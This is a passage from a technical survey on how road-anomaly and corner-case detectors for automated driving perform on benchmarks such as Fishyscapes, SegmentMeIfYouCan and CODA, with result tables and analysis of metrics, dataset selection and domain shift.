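With π = 0.5, p is 0.78 if the network gives 0.6, the disparity check gives 0.7 and the stereo detector finds nothing, which the system treats as a neutral 0.5. If the stereo detector instead gives 0.8, p rises to 0.93. Ramos and colleagues accepted strips with p above 0.7. They chose π = 0.5 to favour obstacles, although the Lost and Found images suggested a value below 0.01.

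| System | Obstacles detected | False detections per frame | Frames with a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Stixels (disparity plus scene labels from a network) | 15.5% | 1.56 | 8.9% |
| Stereo detector alone | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Three-class network alone | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Probabilistic combination | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

Semantic Stixels, an existing system, worked well on common road users, but Ramos and colleagues list small objects of unseen classes among its main limitations. The class labels are probably not the only cause of its low score, because an older Stixel method without them detected only 17.7% of the obstacles. Ramos and colleagues consider this kind of scene model unsuitable for such small objects.

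The other detection rates count an object as found if a single strip matches it. Ramos and colleagues call this an optimistic interpretation that gives an approximate upper bound. The network's lead over the stereo detector is weak evidence that the network detects new objects better, because most of the test objects also appear in the training data and the published rates don't separate these from the new ones.

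The two approaches fail in different situations. The stereo detector was better than the network within 30 metres, while the network kept a high detection rate further away. In a scene with a small child on a toy car, the network found only part of the obstacle because it had learned to treat people and vehicles as background. Adding the stereo evidence recovered the rest. Ramos and colleagues say that in practice the combined system produced one false alarm per 2 km of driving, far fewer than on Lost and Found, which the team had deliberately filled with difficult scenes.

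### Uncertainty and redrawn images in 2019

Most later work used a single camera and tried to get an anomaly score from a segmentation network. One obvious idea was to measure the network's uncertainty. Lis and colleagues tested this in 2019 on Lost and Found and their own RoadAnomaly photographs, using two segmentation networks trained on BDD100K. For one network, they ran each image several times with different units randomly switched off (dropout) and measured how much the outputs varied. For the other, they trained four copies from different random starting points and measured how much their outputs differed.

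Neither measure worked well. The uncertain regions mostly did not overlap the unknown objects, and both measures produced many false alarms in irrelevant parts of the scene.

Lis and colleagues therefore used the segmentation network's mistakes to detect unknown objects. In their method, called image resynthesis, a second network redraws the street scene using only the predicted label map. If the segmentation network has labelled a tyre "road", the redrawn picture shows bare road where the tyre was. A third network then compares the redrawn picture with the original and marks meaningful differences, ignoring others such as the colour of a car. To train this third network without any unknown objects, the team gave known objects random wrong labels and redrew the scene from the altered maps.

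On both datasets, this method ranked above the uncertainty measures. It also beat an earlier detector that learned to reconstruct patches of empty road and did poorly on surfaces unlike the Cityscapes roads it was trained on. The ranking is based on AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, which Blum and colleagues consider unsuitable when normal pixels greatly outnumber anomalous ones. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the lead.

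Resynthesis can miss an unknown object that resembles its false label. In examples from Lis and colleagues, the method missed animals that the network had labelled as people and a load of hay that it had labelled as vegetation, because the redrawn pictures looked similar enough to the originals. The team points out that the label map still showed that something was there. The method also flagged some unusual examples of known classes, including an odd fence and a dark sky. Some apparent false alarms were correct, such as a rubbish bin that the Lost and Found annotators had not labelled as an obstacle.

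### The first Fishyscapes results

In the same year, Blum and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on Fishyscapes. They applied every method to DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network of the time, which had an mIoU of 80.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. The table gives percentages for some of the methods.

| Anomaly score | Pixel AP, Lost & Found | FPR95, Lost & Found | Pixel AP, Static | Cityscapes mIoU |
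|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 80.3 |
| Maximum softmax | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 80.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 80.3 |
| Embedding density, several layers | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 80.3 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 73.8 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 70.5 |

With maximum softmax as the anomaly score, the network reached a pixel AP of 1.8% on the real objects of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, about six times the chance level. This is still useless in practice, because a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels also flags 44.8% of normal ones (FPR95), so fewer than one in a hundred flagged pixels would be anomalous.

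A network can segment familiar classes well, with an mIoU of 80.3%, while its confidence is almost useless for locating unfamiliar objects. The 1.8% score reflects that second task, so the two figures measure different things. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes, was hardly better than confidence.

Embedding density leaves the segmentation network unchanged. A separate model learns which of the network's internal features are common in the training images and gives pixels with rare features a high anomaly score. The version in the table did well on pasted objects, with a pixel AP of 57.2%, but reached only 4.7% on real ones. It had used labelled anomalies from the validation images to decide how much weight to give each layer of the network.

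The remaining methods in the table require retraining. Bayesian DeepLab uses dropout during both training and testing, and compares several runs on the same image. If p_t is the set of class probabilities from run t and H is entropy, the anomaly score is

I = H(average of p_t) − average of H(p_t).

The score is high when the runs confidently disagree, for example when one predicts "person" and another predicts "car". If every run splits the probability evenly between road and pavement, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Unlike softmax entropy, the method can therefore separate ordinary ambiguity from doubt about the model itself.

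The void classifier adds "void" as a twentieth class and trains on the Cityscapes void pixels, which stand in for unknown objects. This raised pixel AP to 10.3% and gave the lowest FPR95 on the Lost & Found images, but mIoU fell by 9.9 points. An alternative method trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly on the same void pixels. It lowered mIoU by only 1.3 points, but its pixel AP of 1.7% was no better than that of maximum softmax.

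Dirichlet DeepLab had by far the highest pixel AP on the real objects. It uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. It treats exp(z_k) as the amount of evidence for class k and uses the total evidence as well as each class's share. In the three-class example above, the total is about 8,655 for the pedestrian and 159 for the tiger, so the method can distinguish them even though their softmax probabilities are identical. Training encourages large totals on known classes and small ones on void pixels.

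Its results were erratic, though. On Lost & Found, its pixel AP was 34.3%, but its FPR95 was 47.4%, slightly worse than that of maximum softmax. On the pasted objects, its FPR95 was 84.6%, not far from the 95% expected from random scores. It therefore ranked many anomalous pixels near the top but ranked others among the most ordinary-looking parts of the image. Blum and colleagues also found that training with special objectives like this one was often unstable or failed to converge.

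Most methods did much better on pasted objects than on real ones. Blum and colleagues attributed the difference to the small size of the real objects and to scenery unlike that of Cityscapes, which caused many false alarms. They concluded that no method was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

The baseline result has hardly changed since then. Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS LAF*, a web page that collects benchmark scores, lists a December 2021 result for maximum softmax with the same pixel AP and an FPR95 of 44.9%. The best entry on the page by that date was SynBoost, which combines redrawn images with measures of uncertainty and had a pixel AP of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8%.

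### The first SegmentMeIfYouCan results

In 2021, Chan and colleagues published results for ten methods on their anomaly track and eleven on their obstacle track. All of them used segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The table gives pixel AP and component F1 as percentages.

| Method | What raises a pixel's anomaly score | Anomaly AP | Anomaly F1 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
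| Maximum softmax | A low top probability | 28.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | The same, after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image | 33.1 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Features far from those of the known classes | 20.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| Dropout | Disagreement between runs of one network | 28.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between several networks | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
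| Void classifier | A high probability for the void class | 36.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Embedding density | Rare features | 37.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | A difference from the redrawn scene | 52.3 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | A difference from the redrawn road | – | – | 52.6 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | A difference from the redrawn scene, plus uncertainty | 56.4 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 40.4 |
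| Maximised entropy | Evenly spread probabilities, after special training | 85.5 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 |

Maximum softmax was again weak, with a pixel AP of 28.0% on the anomaly track, about twice the chance level, and an FPR95 of 72.0%. The other methods borrowed from image classification, ODIN and Mahalanobis, were not much better. Measuring disagreement between runs or networks didn't help either, and the ensemble scored below maximum softmax on both tracks.

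Maximised entropy led both tracks by a wide margin in pixel AP. It uses outlier exposure, in which developers train the network to give high anomaly scores to objects from an unrelated dataset. Chan and colleagues take its success as evidence that such stand-in objects matter. But the void classifier also trains on stand-ins and reached only 36.8% on anomalies and 9.2% on obstacles, so stand-ins were not sufficient on their own. Among the methods without stand-ins, those that redraw the image did best, with 52.3% for image resynthesis on anomalies and 52.6% for road inpainting on obstacles.

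On the anomaly track, every method's component F1 was far below its pixel AP. The same was true on the obstacle track, except for the ensemble and embedding density, which scored close to zero on both measures. Part of the gap comes from the different ways the two measures are calculated. F1 over pixels and F1 over regions are more closely comparable. For maximised entropy, F1 over pixels was 77.4% on anomalies and 79.6% on obstacles, compared with 34.5% and 54.2% over regions.

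The counts behind these percentages are easier to interpret. With an overlap limit of 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Anomalies found, of 262 | False regions in 100 images | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions in 327 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 29 | 714 | 62 | 1,503 |
| Maximised entropy | 147 | 421 | 211 | 158 |

Even the best method missed 44% of the anomalies and 46% of the obstacles at this limit, though some misses were partial detections that overlapped the object too little to count. It also produced about four false regions per image on the anomaly track and one for every two images on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues found that all the methods tended to do poorly on smaller objects.

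Maximised entropy also had the lowest FPR95 on the obstacle track, at 0.8%, although most of the pixels it flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels would still be false alarms. Road inpainting had an FPR95 of 47.1% despite its fairly high pixel AP, because it gave some obstacle pixels anomaly scores almost as low as the road's.

The results also depended heavily on the test images. Embedding density had a pixel AP of 61.7% on the Lost and Found test set, from which Chan and colleagues had removed images with people and bicycles as obstacles. On their own obstacle track, its pixel AP was 0.8%, and it produced more than 11,000 false regions in 327 images at an overlap limit of 0.5. Lost and Found used the same camera setup as Cityscapes, whereas the newer track includes snow, night scenes and several kinds of road surface. Chan and colleagues blame this domain shift for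 the poor results of methods that rely on the statistics of Cityscapes images.

Maximised entropy was more robust, but other methods beat it on two datasets. On the public validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, its pixel AP was 44.3%, about half its score on either SegmentMeIfYouCan track, and SynBoost came first with 64.9%. On the Lost and Found test images, SynBoost (81.8%) and road inpainting (83.0%) both scored higher than maximised entropy (77.9%).

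## How far did object detectors fall on CODA?

An object detector can leave an unfamiliar object without a box, whereas a segmentation network must label every pixel. In 2022, Li and colleagues measured how often detectors miss such objects by running existing models on CODA's 1,500 images without adapting them to the dataset.

### The 2022 experiment

The team tested six standard detectors, each in three versions trained on different driving datasets (SODA10M, BDD100K, and one from the driverless-car company Waymo). They covered the main detector designs of the time. RetinaNet predicts boxes at every position in the image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify them and adjust their edges. Cascade Swin is Cascade R-CNN with a newer network for extracting image features. Deformable DETR and Sparse R-CNN refine a learned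 set of candidate objects.

Each detector received up to four scores:

- **ORIGIN** is its score on held-out images from the dataset it trained on.
- **CORNER** covers all the corner cases in CODA. A box counts whatever its label, because Li and colleagues considered it more important to detect an obstacle than to name it.
- **COMMON** covers only corner cases from the six SODA10M classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. The team merged the four vehicle classes, so calling a truck a car is not an error.
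- **NOVEL** covers the other classes. The detector does not have to name the object correctly, but it must use a label that counts as novel.

The SODA10M detectors have no NOVEL score because all their labels are common classes. Waymo labels all vehicles as one class, so Li and colleagues counted "vehicle" boxes towards both COMMON and NOVEL. They acknowledge that this may favour the Waymo detectors.

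All four scores are average recall (AR), because average precision would penalise correct boxes around ordinary traffic, which the annotators left unboxed. Suppose an image shows one fallen barrier and nine ordinary cars, and a detector boxes all ten perfectly. Only the barrier is annotated, so the detector's precision is 10%, while its recall is 100%.

AR also measures how well the boxes fit. A box with an IoU of 0.62 counts at the thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 but fails at the other seven, so the object counts as only 0.3 of a detection. A detector with an AR of 10% may therefore have missed fewer than 90% of the objects.

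The table gives AR in percent for four of the six detectors.

| Training data | Detector | ORIGIN | CORNER | COMMON | NOVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | RetinaNet | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | – |
| SODA10M | Faster R-CNN | 46.9 | 6.8 | 23.9 | – |
| SODA10M | Cascade R-CNN | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | – |
| SODA10M | Deformable DETR | 49.4 | 7.2 | 34.6 | – |
| BDD100K | RetinaNet | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
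| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| BDD100K | Cascade R-CNN | 41.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| BDD100K | Deformable DETR | 42.3 | 9.0 | 28.5 | 7.0 |
| Waymo | RetinaNet | 47.7 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Waymo | Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 6.8 | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| Waymo | Cascade R-CNN | 48.1 | 6.6 | 18.9 | 5.3 |
| Waymo | Deformable DETR | 49.8 | 7.3 | 28.5 | 5.2 |

Li and colleagues describe the fall from ORIGIN to CORNER as a drop of 30% to 50%, but these figures are percentage points. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M fell from 51.6% to 8.3%, a loss of 43.3 points, or 84% of its original score. Across all 18 standard detectors, the relative loss ranged from 68% to 89%.

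RetinaNet trained on BDD100K had the best CORNER score, 12.8%. It also had the smallest drop, 27.6 points (68%), partly because it started from a lower score. Its recall rose to 23.2% when a box needed an IoU of only 0.5 to count, but it still missed more than three-quarters of the corner cases. It found large objects much more often than small ones, with an AR of 21.0% against 4.1%.

RetinaNet's lead also depends on how many boxes it outputs. With at most ten boxes per image, its CORNER score falls to 4.8%, and the best detector is Cascade Swin trained on SODA10M, with 5.7%. CODA has about four annotated objects per image, but any ordinary traffic that the detector scores higher also takes up some of the ten boxes.

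### Objects the detectors had no label for

More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to novel classes, and Li and colleagues call such objects "inherently undetectable" by detectors trained only on the common classes. The CORNER score is therefore a poor measure of how well those detectors detect the common classes.

A detector trained on SODA10M is trained to box pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles and ignore everything else. Fewer than 10% of the annotated objects in CODA belong to those classes, so a detector that did this perfectly would have a CORNER score below 10%. RetinaNet trained on SODA10M scored 11.9%, so it must also have boxed some unfamiliar objects and given them familiar labels.

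Those boxes could still help a vehicle, because a detector that reports a barrier as a car at least alerts the planner to an obstacle. CORNER is therefore a reasonable measure of the danger for a vehicle that relies on the detector alone. But the low scores mostly reflect the choice of classes in the training data, and a better detector trained on the same classes would not necessarily score higher.

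The BDD100K results support this explanation. Detectors trained on BDD100K averaged the highest CORNER score, 10.4%, compared with 8.1% for SODA10M and 7.4% for Waymo. Li and colleagues attribute this to BDD100K's longer list of classes. They add that developers cannot solve the problem by adding more classes, because nobody can list everything that might appear on a road.

The COMMON column avoids the label problem because it covers pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, which all the detectors had been trained to detect. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M scored 27.2% on these objects, 24.4 points (47%) below its ORIGIN score. The average score of the 18 standard detectors fell from 46.8% to 26.7%, a relative loss of 43%, roughly half their 81% loss on CORNER.

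This remainder is a real weakness, but it applies to a narrow set of objects. COMMON contains fewer than 600 objects, all unusual instances such as an overturned truck or an oddly loaded cyclist, and excludes the ordinary cars in CODA's images. Cascade R-CNN found 47.0% of the COMMON objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so some of the loss comes from badly fitting boxes. The images also come from other cities and cameras, which could lower the score even for familiar-looking vehicles.

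On the ONCE part of CODA, the same Cascade R-CNN scored only 5.6% on CORNER, compared with 8.3% on the whole dataset, while its COMMON score was again 27.2%, according to the supplement to Li and colleagues' paper. An automatic pipeline had selected the ONCE images partly by looking for objects that another detector missed.

### Region proposals, "unknown" labels and single examples

Li and colleagues also tried methods that should depend less on a fixed list of classes. The simplest used only the first stage of Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, the region proposal network, which suggests where objects might be without classifying them. The proposals did not have much higher recall than the full detectors, so the detectors were probably missing the unfamiliar objects at this stage rather than discarding them during classification.

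Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M produced about 1,000 proposals per image, but these scored 7.7% on CORNER, slightly below the complete detector's 8.3%. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the proposals scored 16.0% and the complete detector 15.5%. Most unfamiliar objects therefore never received a well-fitting proposal. Proposal networks learn from the same annotations as the rest of the detector, so their training also treats unlabelled objects as background.

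ORE is an open-world detector, which can report an object as "unknown". It extends Faster R-CNN by grouping the features of known classes more tightly and using an energy score to separate known objects from unknown ones. Trained on SODA10M, it reached 8.3% on CORNER, 1.5 points more than Faster R-CNN, but 18.5% on COMMON, 5.4 points less. Its NOVEL score was 3.4%.

Even that 3.4% is probably optimistic. Li and colleagues fitted ORE's energy score on SODA10M validation images and the whole of CODA, according to their supplement, and then tested it on CODA. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, with an ordinary label set, had a NOVEL score almost three times as high. The comparison is not exact because the training data differ, but it suggests that more labelled classes helped more than an "unknown" label did.

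Few-shot methods adapt a detector using very few examples of a new class. Li and colleagues gave two of them, FsDet and DeFRCN, one example of each of CODA's 34 classes and repeated the experiment five times. Their average scores were 4.9% for FsDet and 6.7% for DeFRCN when the class had to be correct, and 4.2% and 4.5% when any label counted. The scores that require the correct class can be higher because they are averaged over classes, which gives a rare class as much weight as the far more numerous cones and barriers.

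Two anomaly detection methods found 21.8% and 17.7% of the large objects in the KITTI part of CODA at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. The lidar-based pipeline that the team had built to search for corner cases found 44.9% when used as a detector. As with stereo cameras on Lost and Found, measuring the shape of the scene helped find objects that a trained network missed.

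### Training on labelled corner cases

Scores rose sharply within months, in a competition at a 2022 computer vision conference that used the larger CODA2022 dataset. In *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2022), from the Chinese company Meituan, report an AR of 80% on the test set's corner cases. The organisers had allowed participants to train on the labelled validation images.

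The competition ranked entries by the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1. *SDGDet* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the report on the third-placed entry, lists them as average precision on common classes, average precision and average recall on all objects regardless of class, and average recall on corner cases. Precision was more meaningful here than on the original CODA because the annotators had also drawn boxes around the ordinary road users.

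Zhao and colleagues first tried training without the CODA2022 labels. A detector trained on SODA10M had four scores that added up to 1.64 on the validation images. Artificially varying the training images raised the sum to 1.77. They then had a trained model label 100,000 new images and trained again on these pseudo-labels as if people had made them, which raised the sum to 1.93.

The team raised the score to 2.33 by adding many more pseudo-labelled images and an additional detector for unknown objects, using lidar data to filter out that detector's false alarms. Renaming a class added a final 0.13, because the vehicles that SODA10M labels "tram" are labelled "bus" in CODA2022. The finished system scored 2.40 on the test set.

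Training on the labelled validation images then raised the test score to 3.07. Hundreds of thousands of pseudo-labelled images added only 0.02. Similarly, Xu and colleagues reached an AR of 71% on corner cases just by fine-tuning their detector on the validation images. Pseudo-labels and a combination of three models increased it to 76%.

These results show that the detectors of 2022 could learn to find most of CODA's objects once developers supplied labelled examples. They are much weaker evidence about objects that nobody has labelled. The 80% is a score on held-out test images from the same collection as the validation images, and traffic cones are no longer a corner case for a detector that has trained on many of them. The test set contains 14 categories absent from the validation set, but the leaderboard does not score them separately.

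*Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports an AR of 76.6% on corner cases in a CODA validation set, using 5,100 labelled training images. It also reports beating ORE by 71.3 points on corner cases and 60.6 points on all objects. These margins imply ORE scores of 5.3% and 19.2%, which exactly match ORE's CORNER and COMMON scores on the ONCE part of the original CODA. If the figures come from there, the 60.6-point margin compares recall on all objects with recall on a few known classes.

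Training on one version of CODA can also contaminate a test on the other, because the two share 1,057 images. *OpenNet* (2023) presents a detector that learns new classes in stages. It uses CODA2022 classes for the later stages and tests on the original CODA. Scores from this setup are valid only if developers remove the shared images from training. CODA2022's test labels became public in February 2024, according to the release log of CODA (2021), so overfitting is now a risk for that version as well.

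### Detectors that accept any word

Open-vocabulary detectors address the label mismatch more directly because they have no fixed list of classes. The user supplies words such as "barrier" or "stroller", and the detector compares a numerical representation of each word with representations of regions in the image. This works for many objects because the detector has been trained on large collections of images paired with text or object names.

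Open-vocabulary detectors must be given the names of the objects to look for. Testing them with the names of CODA's classes would assume that developers know in advance what will appear on the road. *UNCOVER* (2024), which presents a real-time detector for unknown road objects, therefore used a GPT language model to list 57 objects likely to matter in traffic, including "buggy", "trash bin" and "animal". These names served as prompts for two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. The new detector needed no such list because it had been trained on a wide range of additional objects, and it had higher recall than YOLO-World on every dataset in the comparison.

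Prompt wording also affects the results. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested several detectors on Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly21. The open-vocabulary models Grounding DINO and OmDet beat YOLOv8, a conventional detector. Grounding DINO did better on Lost and Found with separate prompts than with several prompts combined. YOLO-World detected small objects poorly on that dataset, but it did best on the large objects in RoadAnomaly21 with a combined prompt.

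Adding a language model to a conventional detector brought only a small gain on the original CODA. In *MR-MLLM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with DETR, a detector trained on SODA10M, and the CORNER score rose from 5.5% to 7.6%. Unlike DETR alone, the combined system could report novel objects, but its NOVEL score was 2.5%.

Other researchers are still trying to find unknown objects without naming them. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) start from a Deformable DETR detector trained on 80 everyday classes. They found that its confidence scores separated known objects from background well, but that the scores for unknown objects largely overlapped with those for background. Their method, NAN-SPOT, adds a measure of how strongly the detector's internal units respond to a candidate object:

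NAN = (sum of the absolute values of all units) / (number of units with a value above zero).

Four units with values 3, 0, 1 and 0 give 4/2 = 2, while values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4/4 = 1. The total response is the same, but the measure is higher when fewer units produce it. A small model combines this measure with the detector's confidence and the box's size and position to estimate whether the box contains any object. Training this model takes minutes and requires a few hundred images.

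Zhang and colleagues ran NAN-SPOT on CODA and show pictures in which it marks road barriers as unknown, but they give no scores for that dataset. On COCO-Open, a set of everyday photographs in which they labelled unknown objects more thoroughly than earlier datasets had, NAN-SPOT reached a recall of 39.2% on unknown objects, compared with 37.6% for the best of four older open-world detectors. Without the new measure, NAN-SPOT's recall was 37.4%, so most of its performance came from information that was already available.

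## How much of the drop comes from the datasets themselves?

The low scores could partly reflect how researchers built the datasets and scored the models. On CODA, the detectors had no label for most of the objects. Other possible causes are biased selection, mismatched measures, unfamiliar scenery, small objects and label errors. Each explains part of the gap on some datasets, but large failures remain after allowing for them. Some features of the datasets also make the scores too high.

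### Selection in CODA

Suppose two detectors each find 80 of 100 unusual objects on a road, and the second finds only 5 of the 20 that the first misses. The second detector's recall is 80% on all 100 objects but 25% on a dataset of just those 20.

Li and colleagues selected part of CODA in a similar way. For the ONCE images, their pipeline dropped any object that a strong detector, a Cascade R-CNN, had recognised. They later tested this design among others, so the filtering detector may have missed the same kinds of objects as the detectors in the experiment.

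All 18 standard detectors had a lower CORNER score (average recall on all annotated corner cases) on the ONCE part than on the whole dataset. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, the best of them, fell from 12.8% to 10.2%. This understates the difference, because the whole dataset includes the ONCE part. ONCE supplies 4,413 of the 5,937 objects, so RetinaNet's score on the other 1,524 is about

(5,937 × 12.8% − 4,413 × 10.2%) / 1,524 ≈ 20%.

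By the same calculation, the 18 detectors averaged 6% on the ONCE part and 16% on the rest. They averaged 46.8% on held-out images and 8.7% on the whole of CODA. Even if selection explained the entire difference between the parts, it would account for only about 7 of the 38 points lost.

Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the ONCE part to the pipeline, but the parts also differ in country, classes and number of annotated objects per image, which is about eight in the nuScenes part and one or two in the KITTI part. The KITTI results are also evidence against the pipeline as the main cause, because the team built that part without the pipeline and it was no easier. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN found 6.7% of the medium-sized and 8.3% of the large objects in the KITTI part, which has no small ones. On the ONCE part, it found between 8.3% and 15.1% of the objects, depending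 on its training data. The higher scores outside ONCE must therefore come mainly from the 134 nuScenes images.

The pipeline supplied at most about a third of the annotated objects in the ONCE part, and its boxes had an average recall (AR) of only 5.1% against the finished annotations.

There is still some sign that the detectors share blind spots. Cascade R-CNN scored 26% to 42% lower on the ONCE part than on the whole dataset, depending on its training data. Deformable DETR, which works quite differently, scored only 13% to 25% lower. For the common classes, however, 15 of the 18 detectors scored slightly higher on the ONCE part, even though the filter was meant to remove the common objects that a detector recognises.

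### Scores on different scales

Li and colleagues at least compared average recall with average recall. For segmentation, the standard score is mIoU and the anomaly score is pixel AP, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The network that Chan and colleagues used for maximum softmax had an mIoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images and a pixel AP of 28.0% on their anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21. These scores are 62 points apart, but they can move in opposite directions. When developers retrained that type of network for maximised entropy, its mIoU fell by one point while its pixel AP rose to 85.5%. Image resynthesis reached a pixel AP of 52.3% using an older network with an mIoU of only 79.9%.

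Pixel AP is also hard to compare between datasets, because precision depends on how common anomalies are. If π is the anomalous share of the scored pixels, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

A detector that catches half the anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones would have a precision of 89% on RoadAnomaly21, where 14.4% of pixels are anomalous. On the obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, where 0.31% are anomalous, its precision would be only 13%, even though it separates the two kinds of pixel equally well.

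The table applies this to the maximum softmax scores. The chance levels come from the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues published. The last column gives each score's gain over chance as a fraction of the largest possible gain, or (AP − chance)/(100% − chance).

| Dataset | Chance level | Pixel AP, maximum softmax | Multiple of chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 1.9 | 16% |
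| RoadObstacle21 | 0.31% | 15.7% | 51 | 15% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 0.28% | 5.6% | 20 | 5% |
| Lost and Found, without known classes | 0.78% | 30.1% | 39 | 30% |
| LiDAR guided Small Obstacle | 0.19% | 0.7% | 4 | 0.5% |

Maximum softmax had a better raw score on anomalies than on obstacles, but relative to chance it did far better on obstacles. In the last column, the two results are about level. FPR95 was better on the obstacle track, at 16.6% against 72.0% on the anomaly track. One likely reason is that only the road is scored on the obstacle track, so the method isn't penalised for low confidence at the edges of buildings and trees.

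The 15.7% is therefore a real but weak signal. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels would belong to obstacles. The 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21 is poor by every measure in the comparison. A scarcity of anomalous pixels cannot be the reason, because about one in seven scored pixels is anomalous.

### Unfamiliar roads

Domain shift, a change in place, weather, camera or scenery, can make an ordinary road look like an anomaly. Chan and colleagues split the obstacle track by scene and scored each group separately. They note that cracks and leaves may cause false alarms, and that gravel or wet road may differ enough from the training images to be mistaken for an anomaly. The table gives pixel AP in percent.

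| Scene | Images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Maximised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 96.9 |
| Grey asphalt in a village and forest | 66 | 43.4 | 84.7 | 94.8 |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| Cracked road surrounded by snow | 40 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 77.1 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
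| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 43.2 |
| All seven together | 327 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 85.1 |
| Night (separate track) | – | 6.0 | 14.2 | 41.0 |
| Snowstorm (separate track) | – | 1.6 | 21.2 | 30.5 |

Mahalanobis scored 20.9% overall, lower than its score on six of the seven surfaces. The overall score is calculated by ranking pixels from all the images together. Glare on one road probably received higher anomaly scores than real obstacles on another, so no single threshold suited every surface. The groups also differ in objects and distances, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the road surface.

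*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) kept the pasted objects in the public Fishyscapes Static images but changed the scenes by adding random smog, colour shifts and blur. One of the methods tested, PEBAL, uses outlier exposure, which here means training on street images with pasted objects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Pixel AP, original | Pixel AP, altered | FPR95, original | FPR95, altered |
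|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 19.1 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Maximised entropy | 72.9 | 52.3 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| PEBAL | 92.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 97.2 |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 93.6 | 87.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

On the altered images, all three methods without ATTA had to flag nearly every normal pixel to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Adding ATTA recovered most of the performance PEBAL had lost on the same images, so the drop cannot be mainly because smog and blur make the objects harder to see.

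ATTA adjusts the network to each test image without using any labels. Many networks rescale their internal values with averages stored during training, and these averages no longer fit an image full of smog. ATTA compares the image's own averages with the stored ones and estimates the probability P that the scenery is unfamiliar. It then uses a mixture:

new average = P × (average in this image) + (1 − P) × (average in training).

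It then splits the anomaly scores into low and high groups, treats the clearest pixels in each as if they had labels, and briefly retrains the last part of the network on them.

The team chose ATTA's settings on the altered images, so the recovery there is probably overstated. With the same settings, ATTA raised PEBAL's pixel AP on the RoadAnomaly web photographs from 45.1% to 59.1%, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score. Correcting the averages alone raised it to 55.8%. That correction uses no information about which objects are unknown, so unfamiliar scenery probably lowered PEBAL's score on those photographs by at least ten points.

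Unfamiliar scenery also lowers a network's accuracy on classes it knows. Blum and colleagues ran their DeepLabv3+ network on a mixture of foggy scenes and varied street images, ignoring every pixel outside the Cityscapes classes. It scored 45.5% mIoU, compared with 80.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Both scores cover the same classes, so they can be compared directly, and the network lost 35 points even though no unknown objects were scored. This drop reflects a weakness of the model rather than a flaw in the test, since vehicles do meet fog and unfamiliar streets.

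In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that unfamiliar scenery and unfamiliar objects need different remedies. Methods trained to detect unknown objects also gave high anomaly scores to known objects that looked different, such as cars in new colours or pedestrians in different clothes, while those trained to cope with new scenery tended to give low scores to everything, including unknown objects.

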